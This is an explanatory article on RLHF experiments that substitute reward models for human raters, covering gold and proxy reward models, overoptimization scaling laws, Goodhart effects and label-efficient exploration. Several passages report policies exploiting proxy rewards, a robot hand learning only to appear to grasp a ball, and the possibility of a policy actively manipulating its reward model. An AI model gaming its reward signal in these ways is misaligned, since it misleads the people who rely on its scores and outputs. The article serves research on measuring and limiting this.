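# When a Reward Model Stands In for Human Raters: What Alignment Experiments Can and Cannot Conclude

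## What does it mean for a reward model to play the human?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that turns behaviour into a number, and the system learns by trial and error to raise that number. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a suitable reward is hard to write down for a task such as controlling a household robot, and that a learner will exploit loopholes in a rule that only roughly matches the goal. In RLHF, people judge examples of behaviour instead of writing the rule. Two research groups independently introduced the underlying idea in 2011 as preference-based reinforcement learning, and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

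Human judgements are expensive and slow to collect, so many RLHF experiments now use a program instead of people to supply them. Often the same program also grades the result. The conclusions such an experiment can support depend on which parts of the human's role the program has taken over.

### The feedback loop

Training starts with a policy, which for a chatbot is the language model that developers want to improve. The policy writes two responses to the same prompt. A rater reads both and picks one, and that choice is recorded as a preference label. Developers use many thousands of these labels to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher. The reward model scores the responses in place of human raters because reinforcement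 learning needs far more judgements than people can give.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues built this loop for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. Labelling, reward model training and policy training all ran at once. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual version for language models, in which developers first teach the model to follow instructions, then collect labels and fit the reward model, and then optimize the policy.

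The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, connects the reward model's numbers to the raters' choices. If response A has reward R(A) and response B has reward R(B), the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

This is a logistic function of the difference in rewards, so adding ten points to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, while doubling every reward pushes each probability away from one half. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each label contributes a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the response the rater chose.

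A reward model only estimates what people want, so a policy can earn high rewards for poor responses. Overoptimization begins when raising the reward model's score further makes the true quality worse. Researchers therefore track how far the policy has moved from where it started, usually with KL divergence. This is the log of the ratio between the trained policy's probability for a response and the starting policy's, averaged over the responses the trained policy produces. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the starting policy gives two responses equal chances and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Lambert reports that most RLHF systems subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its start.

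Best-of-n optimizes against a reward model without further training the policy. It draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The usual formula for its KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives about 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. This is strictly an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact divergence in small examples, where the exact figure levels off. A policy with only four equally likely responses shows why. Its divergence can't exceed log 4, or 1.4 nats, however many draws it makes, while the formula keeps growing.

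Researchers usually measure the finished policy by its win rate against a fixed reference policy. Both policies answer the same prompts, a judge compares each pair of answers, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the finished policy's answer. To interpret a win rate of 60%, a reader needs to know the reference policy, the prompts and the judge.

### Replacing the person

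A simulator is whatever gives labels in place of people. It may be a hand-written reward function. Christiano and colleagues compared their human raters with one such function, a "synthetic oracle" that picked the clip with the higher true task reward. It may be a prompted language model, as in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). Or it may be a learned reward model, usually a large one trained on real human labels. When an experiment treats a learned reward model's scores as the truth, that model is called a gold reward model. Its labels then train a separate, usually smaller proxy reward model, and the policy optimizes against the proxy.

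Suppose a gold reward model gives response A a reward of 1.2 and response B a reward of 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the difference of 0.8 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69, that a rater would pick A. The experimenter must then choose how to turn this probability into a label. A deterministic simulator always picks the response with the higher reward, here A, while a sampling simulator picks A with probability 0.69.

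| Simulator | Ten labels for the same pair | Share of labels for A |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A A A A A A A A A A | 100% |
| Sampling | A A B A A A B A B A | 70% in this draw, 69% in the long run |

The choice between deterministic and sampled labels affects what the proxy can learn. Deterministic labels don't show how far apart the two rewards are, so rewards of 12 and 0.4 would produce the same row of A's. Sampled labels do, since log(0.69/0.31) recovers the difference of 0.8, but this takes many labels, and 31% of them favor the response with the lower reward. Label counts from the two kinds of simulator are therefore not comparable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses deterministic labels, while *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) samples them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*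 (2026) covers both cases, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model.

Companies also train products on labels from AI systems, a practice known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The developer wants a good model, even if the labels look nothing like a person's. A simulator, by contrast, has to reproduce what would have happened with people, including their inconsistency, so Dubois and colleagues added noise to their simulated labels.

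### Labelling, selection and scoring

A simulator can be used for up to three tasks in one experiment. It can label data, select among checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) and training settings such as the learning rate, and produce the final score, usually a win rate.

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave all three jobs to one simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It labelled pairs of responses to as many as 200,000 prompts. The team used its win rates on another 1,000 prompts to choose settings and, for the baseline method, the best checkpoint. The published results report its win rates on a final 1,000 prompts. An earlier experiment, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), also used one simulator for labelling and scoring.

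Other work divides the jobs between people and software. For *Gemma* (2024), the report on Google's open models, human raters gave the preference labels, and a large model rated outputs automatically while the developers tuned their settings. People then judged the release candidates, and Gemma 7B had a win rate of 61.2% against a rival model, Mistral 7B, on about 1,000 prompts. Christiano and colleagues had people do the labeling and used software only for scoring, measuring the resulting policies by the true task reward.

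This division matters because, if one simulator does all three jobs, the evaluation shares the errors in the training labels. Suppose the simulator adds a little reward for length, whatever the content. Training on its labels then makes the policy's answers longer, its win rates favour the checkpoint with the longest answers, and its final score counts the extra length as improvement. Fresh prompts guard against a policy that has merely memorized its training prompts, but they don't remove the length bias, because the same simulator scores the answers.

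The win rate also depends on how it is computed. Asghari and colleagues average the simulator's preference probabilities over the prompts, so a policy whose reward exceeds the reference's by 0.8 on every prompt would get a win rate of 69%. The same policy would score 100% if the experimenter instead counted how often it had the higher reward.

### Why experimenters accept the substitute

The most obvious reason to use a reward model in place of human raters is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Human labels for the 300,000 comparisons in the largest dataset in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* would cost $300,000 at a dollar each.

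People are also slow and inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so thousands of comparisons took hours, while the oracle answered immediately. One contractor strayed from the usual labelling schedule, and the learning curve for that robot was irregular. A frozen simulator gives the same rewards every time, in any laboratory that has a copy. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated all their feedback, citing reproducibility and scale.

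A reward model is useful as a simulated human because it gives the experimenter a ground truth that can be queried without limit. A person can say which of two responses is better but cannot report a preference probability such as 0.69. Estimating that probability from human choices with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 86 labels for a single pair. The reward model returns it in one query, and can do so for every checkpoint of every run. Gao and colleagues needed that many measurements to fit curves to overoptimization, and human labels would have cost too much.

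Experimenters usually justify the substitute by making it much larger than the policy it labels. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than their 9-billion-parameter policies so that its choices would be more complex than anything the policies could represent, as human choices may be. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* gives the same reason for pairing a Gemini Pro simulator with the much smaller Gemini Nano. This rules out a simulator that is trivially easy to copy. But complexity is only a weak resemblance to people, because a large network's choices can be complex and still differ from theirs.

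### Five kinds of conclusion

Experiments with simulators support claims of quite different strength, and it helps to keep them apart.

| Conclusion | Example of a claim | What must hold when people take over |
|---|---|---|
| Single labels | The simulator picks the response that a person would pick | Agreement on individual pairs |
| Shape of a curve | Quality rises, peaks and then falls as optimization goes on | The same shape, with the peak in about the same place |
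| Ranking of methods | Method X beats method Y | The same order |
| Label-efficiency ratio | X needs a tenth of the labels that Y needs | The same ratio at the same level of performance |
| Absolute quality for people | X's responses win 60% of comparisons | The same figure from human judges |

Label efficiency is the number of preference labels a method needs to reach a given performance, and researchers usually state it as a ratio to a baseline. Asghari and colleagues report that their method needed fewer than 20,000 simulated labels to match what the baseline achieved with 200,000, a ratio of more than ten.

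None of these conclusions guarantees the others. A simulator might match human preferences on only two pairs in three and still rank methods correctly, if its errors affect all methods equally. Another might match them on nine pairs in ten but get the ranking wrong because its errors all favour one method's style. A simulator that adds five points to every policy's win rate preserves the ranking but makes every win rate wrong.

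Switching from simulated to human labels can change the ratio between two methods' label requirements even when their ranking stays the same. Suppose method X needs 20,000 simulated labels to reach some win rate and method Y needs 200,000. If human labels are noisier, X might need 80,000 and Y 400,000. X is still the better method, but its advantage has fallen from tenfold to fivefold. The ratio stays the same only if the switch multiplies both requirements by the same factor. There is no general reason to expect this, because a method designed to select informative comparisons may respond to noise very differently from one that selects them at random.

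Any of the five can be true inside the simulation. "With these labels, X reached this score sooner than Y" is a fact about a set of programs, and another laboratory can check it by rerunning them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) makes only claims of this kind. Its gold evaluator is a large model trained on a human-derived dataset and then frozen. The paper presents its results as relative to that evaluator, which it distinguishes from an independently established measure of human writing quality.

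Transfer is the further claim that the result also holds when people give the labels and judge the outcome. Testing it requires people to replace the simulator in both roles. If people judge a policy trained on simulated labels, the experiment tests whether those labels train a good policy. That matters to a developer who plans to ship the policy, but it doesn't show how many human labels the method would have needed. If people give the labels but the simulator does the scoring, its bias toward length, or any other bias, still affects the result. To avoid both problems, Dubois and colleagues ran methods once with simulated labels and a simulated judge, and again with human labels and human judges.

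Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias, so a million labels from a simulator that favors long answers will give a precise result that is still biased toward long answers.

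## What do gold-reward-model experiments show about overoptimization and data?

Researchers had often seen overoptimization before 2022, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully, and later experiments with gold reward models follow their design. Gao's team found that as a policy optimizes against a proxy, the gold score rises and then falls along a smooth curve, and they fitted formulas to that curve. Their results on how much data the proxy needs are less regular.

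### The original experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already trained on human-written demonstrations, generated pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model deterministically labeled 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on 90,000 pairs and kept the other 10,000 for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, after the team excluded two smaller ones that did little better than guessing.

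The team then optimized against each proxy using best-of-n and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model, after shifting each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. As optimization went on, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

One sample prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, the top answer was a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the top answer was a sentence about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55. Gold scores for single prompts jump around like this, and the smooth curves appear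 only in averages over many prompts.

### Two formulas and where they peak

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Doubling a small change to the policy roughly doubles its effect on reward but quadruples the KL divergence, so reward plotted against d starts out close to a straight line. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports such a line for the proxy score when training used human labels.

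For the gold score R, they found that these formulas fit well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, α measures how fast optimization raises the gold reward, and β measures how strongly overoptimization lowers it. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold for policies very close to the starting policy.

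Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope for best-of-n is α − 2βd, so its curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The slope for reinforcement learning is α − β − β log d, so its curve peaks when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the original formulas gives the peak heights.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | βe^(α/β − 1) |
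| Distance d at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

(Gao and colleagues label a plot of maximum best-of-n scores with α/2β, but that expression is the distance to the peak. The height is α²/4β.)

In an example with invented coefficients, increasing β by 10% moves the reinforcement learning peak much more than the best-of-n peak. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, best-of-n peaks at d = 3, which is a KL divergence of 9 nats, or about 22,000 draws. A 10% larger β moves that peak to 7.4 nats. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, reinforcement learning peaks at 55 nats, and a 10% larger β moves the peak to 32. If human labels change the coefficients even slightly, a fitted reinforcement learning curve can therefore have the right shape and still be a poor guide to when to stop.

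Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the early part of each run and extrapolated it, but this was a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose that formula.

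Both coefficients for best-of-n changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. Larger proxies therefore allowed more optimization before the gold score began to fall. Policy size mattered less, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

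KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence both to reach its peak gold score and to pass it. When the team plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. The usual KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no better than without the penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. The team warns that this result may depend on their training settings.

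In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main pattern with open models, then tested whether groups of reward models are less prone to it.

### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues explain their coefficients with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four types in 2018, two of which matter most here.

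Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent random error with an average of zero. Choosing the response with the highest proxy score then partly selects for good responses and partly for lucky errors. If both quantities are normally distributed, the expected gold score for a response with proxy score x is

mean gold score + (x − mean gold score) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

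If the two variances are equal, only half of any gain in proxy score is real. Under this model, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, but more slowly.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to a different effect, extremal Goodhart. Optimization pushes the policy toward responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, and the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold for those responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers that are far too long.

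On this reading, noise explains why α is smaller than the slope of the proxy score, and unfamiliar responses explain β. β falls as proxy size increases, which would mean that larger proxies score unfamiliar responses more accurately. This account is plausible, but Gao and colleagues didn't test it by varying noise and unfamiliarity separately. They also don't expect their curves to capture adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy actively manipulates its proxy, because their GPT-3-series models were too weak to do this. They advise caution in extrapolating to more capable systems.

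### How much data the proxy needs

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance, and optimizing against them gained little. Above that number, more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, and larger proxies generally improved faster.

Repeating the same data barely lowered the proxy's loss. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, per comparison. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 brought it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues conclude that the number of distinct labels matters, and that the weak proxies weren't weak simply because they had too few training steps.

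The 2,000 figure is a poor guide to how many human labels a project needs. Larger proxies didn't cross the threshold much earlier than small ones. According to a footnote, this result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artifact of the setup. Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment needed only about 900 human labels, though on a very different task.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model but irregularly with the number of comparisons it was trained on, and Gao and colleagues did not fit a law for data size.

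They suggested that two proxies with the same loss on test data might hold up equally well to optimization, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. Their results gave this idea weak support. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* gives a reason not to extend it to different kinds of proxy. Language models judged pairs of stories and served as proxies for a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Some wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak gold rating.

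With 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained against the immediate-answer judge peaked at 961 rating points. The one trained against the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by the end of the run. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. Either way, a proxy's accuracy on a fixed test set isn't enough to tell how far a policy can safely optimize against it.

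### Fresh labels in several rounds

Companies often collect labels in rounds. They optimize the policy for a while, gather new labels on its latest responses, train a new proxy and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score. The sum over k rounds is

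R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Covering the same distance in k rounds instead of one yields a gain of βd log k. Fresh labels reduce the damage associated with β but leave the losses from noise in α unchanged.

The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption. They also expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. The formula is optimistic, because it puts the peak gold score for k rounds at k times the peak for one round, reached at k times the distance. Ten rounds would therefore give ten times the benefit of one.

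Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and found much smaller returns. The best approach pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original version each round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but progress leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

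When the policy is restarted each round, distances don't add up across rounds, so that result doesn't test the formula directly. Continuing from the latest policy comes closer to testing it, and that method worked worst. Policies that had overoptimized in the second round didn't recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps in each round, so stopping each round at its peak might have worked better. Still, their result is evidence against assuming that every round starts with the same prospects as the first.

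### A law for data and optimization together

Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias proposed the missing formula for data in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from its start, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

The smaller quantity sets the limit. If K is small, the policy can't move far enough to use all the information in the labels, and if K is large, it runs out of information about which responses are good. The formula suggests letting K grow in step with log M.

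The proof treats alignment as a selection problem. It assumes a large collection of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, and the policy must choose among the suitable ones.

To derive the limit set by K, start with a policy that chooses without any knowledge of the rewards, so its expected gain is zero. A standard inequality from information theory limits the expected gain of a policy K nats away to K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). That matches the first part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gold score rises in proportion to √KL.

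The number of comparisons, M, limits the reward a policy can reach because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, and even a policy that knew all their rewards could only pick the best one. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and the exact argument gives an upper limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

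A simple design gets close to this limit. The experimenter compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses about M comparisons and ranks them all, then picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt, within the KL budget. For large M, the gain is at worst a factor of √2 below the upper limit, because taking the square root of M only halves its logarithm. Noisy labels eventually give the same growth if the experimenter ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win.

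This proof explains why the gold reward reaches a limit, but not why it then falls. The proof assumes an ideal proxy, equal to the expected gold reward given all the labels, and optimizing harder against it can't lower the expected gold reward. The decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from real proxies falling short of this ideal.

The law also makes estimates of label efficiency very sensitive to small differences in performance. If performance grows as √log M, a method that performs 10% better than a baseline with 10,000 labels matches what the baseline would achieve with about 69,000. A small error in measuring performance therefore produces a large error in the estimated label savings.

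### How well the law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score reached at any level of optimization. Only someone who can see the gold scores can stop at that point, so the results describe the best case.

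These experiments used two optimization methods, best-of-n and exponential tilting, which gives sampled responses more weight the higher their proxy reward. Tilting imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but neither method trains a policy.

Some runs used sampled labels, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the deterministic ones. The law still fitted, though less closely. The table gives R², the share of variation each formula explains, for four of the runs with tilting.

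| Proxy size | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Deterministic | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | Sampled | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | Sampled | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | Deterministic | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they separate √log M from log M much less well. With the smallest proxy (0.6 billion parameters), statistical tests could not distinguish the two formulas in any of the runs, though log M fitted slightly better in both noisy sets. The tests did favor √log M for the two larger proxies with deterministic labels.

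The two formulas are hard to distinguish because they give almost the same curve over this range. If they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. They diverge clearly only beyond the range of the data. At 30 million comparisons, the gain over the 600-comparison proxy would be 59% larger than at 300,000 under √log M, and 74% larger under log M. The experiment supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but the evidence for the square root is mostly theoretical.

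In these runs, some of the ten proxies in each fit learned from fewer than 2,000 comparisons. The fits are so close that a flat stretch below that number is unlikely, so the 2,000-comparison threshold may be specific to the older models that Gao and colleagues used.

Two features of the test limit what we can conclude from the law about data. Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Larger datasets were therefore always more varied, and collecting extra labels on the same prompts might produce a different curve. The theory also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but they weren't in the four prompts the team examined. The good fit suggests that this assumption isn't critical.

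A more important restriction is that the theory assumes the experimenter picks pairs without any information about their rewards. Adaptive methods deliberately break this assumption by using earlier labels to choose the next comparison or by drawing new responses from an improved policy, so the theory places no limit on what they can achieve.

Sorting shows how much adaptive collection can reduce the number of comparisons needed. With noiseless labels, guaranteeing a complete ranking of 60,000 responses takes about 1.8 billion comparisons if the experimenter fixes all the pairs in advance. A standard sorting algorithm, which picks each pair based on earlier answers, needs fewer than a million. Real labels are noisy and RLHF doesn't need a perfect ranking, so this ratio doesn't predict how large the reduction would be in practice. But the example shows that a very large reduction from adaptive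 collection wouldn't contradict the 2026 law. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work, along with tests on human preferences and on policies that actually undergo training.

### What human raters saw

The rise and fall also appears when people do the judging. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, with people both supplying the preference labels and judging the finished summaries. To see how far optimization could go, they trained a series of policies against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

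Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the reward model predicted further gains while the labelers' preference for the summaries fell, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their choices. At a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the starting policy, the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, but they were long, misspelled and strangely alike. The phrase "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" appeared in summaries about a landlord and about a roommate. The team's main policies stayed much closer to the starting policy, at 14 and 18 nats.

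Stiennon and colleagues' result is direct human evidence for the shape of the curve. But it comes from one task and one reward model, and they didn't fit coefficients, so it can't show whether a gold model would have put the peak in the right place. AlpacaFarm later added curves from human raters on general instructions.

Another of their findings matches the simulation more closely. They report that labelers judged best-of-n and reinforcement learning policies with the same average reward to be similar in quality, even though reinforcement learning had moved further in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues later found nearly the same thing with a gold model in place of the labelers.

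Their labelers' edits also revealed the kind of error that extremal Goodhart requires. When people edited summaries to improve them and also made them shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the team's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

There is less human evidence on the effect of data. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons and found that each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, while doubling the model size added about 1.8. A constant gain per doubling means that accuracy grows logarithmically with data, which is broadly in line with the 2026 law. But accuracy on test comparisons doesn't directly measure the quality of an optimized policy, and even the smallest dataset was well above 2,000 comparisons.

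*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* used a cheaper check that falls between a gold model and a human panel. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the team split its human preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then optimized policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the first model scoring the policy too high. Larger reward models were more robust, as in Gao and colleagues' simulation.

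### Errors that a gold model can't reveal

Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not transfer to people because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. Their gold model and their proxies were all GPT-3-series models. If such models share a weakness, such as a bias toward confident-sounding answers, the policy can exploit it and both scores will rise. Human raters might see the answers getting worse while the gold score is still rising. The gold model would then make overoptimization look milder than it is, or make it seem to start later than it does. Training reward models on separate halves of a dataset has the same problem when they start from similar language models.

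Repeating the experiment with another gold model only helps if that model makes different mistakes. Coste et al. and Wolf et al. both used the same 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, so their agreement is little evidence that people would agree.

Checking the gold model against human data before the experiment doesn't establish that it will be accurate after optimization. The 32-billion-parameter judge in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* matched 79% of labels derived from Reddit votes on stories written by people. Optimization produces stories unlike any of these. Overoptimization occurs among those new stories, and the judge's accuracy on them is unknown.

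Gao and colleagues stress another limit, which also applies to human labels. Their experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. Raters sometimes choose a response that only looks right. In Christiano and colleagues' work, this led a robot hand to learn to appear to grasp a ball. Stiennon and colleagues tried to avoid repeating a similar failure from an earlier summarization project, where labelers were satisfied with summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. In a gold-model experiment, the labels are correct by definition, so this kind of failure can't occur.

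## How was a thousandfold saving in human labels estimated without human raters?

Experimenters may need far fewer labels if they use earlier ones to choose the next comparison. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari and colleagues measured a more than tenfold saving in labels for a language model and projected a thousandfold saving for larger experiments. The Gemini-based simulator, not human raters, supplied every label and score for both figures.

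### Four ways to use the labels

The starting policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned from example responses but had not yet undergone RLHF. An unchanged copy served as the reference for every win rate. When the policies wrote responses for labeling, they sampled each token (a word or part of a word) from the five most probable, so that two responses to the same prompt would differ. For the final evaluation, they always took the most probable token.

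Each of the 200,000 training prompts produced one sampled label. Labels arrived in batches of 64, so a full run had 3,125 batches. The team compared four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Who writes the responses | Which pair gets a label | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting policy | Two independent samples | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | Two independent samples | Every 400 batches, from their starting weights |
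| Online RLHF | The current policy | Two of 16 samples, at random | After every batch |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy | The two of 16 samples whose comparison looks most informative | After every batch |

Offline RLHF is the baseline for both headline ratios. All its labels are for responses from the starting policy, though the trained policy produces quite different ones. Periodic RLHF switches to responses from the updated policy every 25,600 labels, but must retrain both the reward model and the policy each time. Switching more often improves the result but multiplies the computation. The online methods avoid retraining by adjusting both models a little after every batch.

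### The affirmative nudge

In online training, the policy can improve for a while before its win rate collapses, a known problem that Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse or lowering the learning rate limits the damage, but also limits how good the policy gets.

Their remedy is a small change to the learning signal. For each response in a pair, the policy receives the signal p − 1/2, where p is the reward model's predicted probability that this response beats the other. A positive signal makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The affirmative nudge adds a small positive constant ε:

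signal = p − 1/2 + ε

Suppose p is 0.7 for the better response and 0.3 for the worse one. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2. With an ε of 0.05 (an invented value), they become +0.25 and −0.15, so training raises the better response's probability more strongly than it lowers the worse one's. If the two are equally good, it raises both slightly. The team shows that the nudge prevents the collapse, but doesn't test why. One plausible reason is that lowering a response's probability must raise the probability of other text, which the reward model may never have learned to score.

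The team also trained the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model. This approach beat offline RLHF but not their online method. Most rival studies use a popular technique of this kind, direct preference optimization (DPO), so the comparison matters later in this section.

### Choosing the most informative pair

Information-directed exploration needs an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues obtain it from an ensemble of 100 small networks, called heads, which each compute a reward from the same internal representation of a prompt and response. Each head combines a fixed random network with one trained on the labels. The random networks make the heads' rewards differ until training on the labels brings them closer together. The ensemble adds well under 5% to the reward model's parameters.

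For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 heads predicts a preference probability for every pair, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair whose predictions have the greatest variance.

This rule favors pairs with high variance across the heads' predictions, which aren't always the pairs with an average prediction near 0.5. Suppose the average is 0.5 for two pairs. On the first, every head predicts 0.5, so the variance is zero and another label would add little information. On the second, half the heads predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, so the variance is 0.16 and a label would be evidence about which half is wrong.

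One of the paper's examples is a prompt asking for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

The online methods train the policy on the labeled pair and also on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards among the 16. The uncertain pairs mainly improve the reward model, which is then used to choose clearly contrasting responses for training the policy.

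### The measured gain

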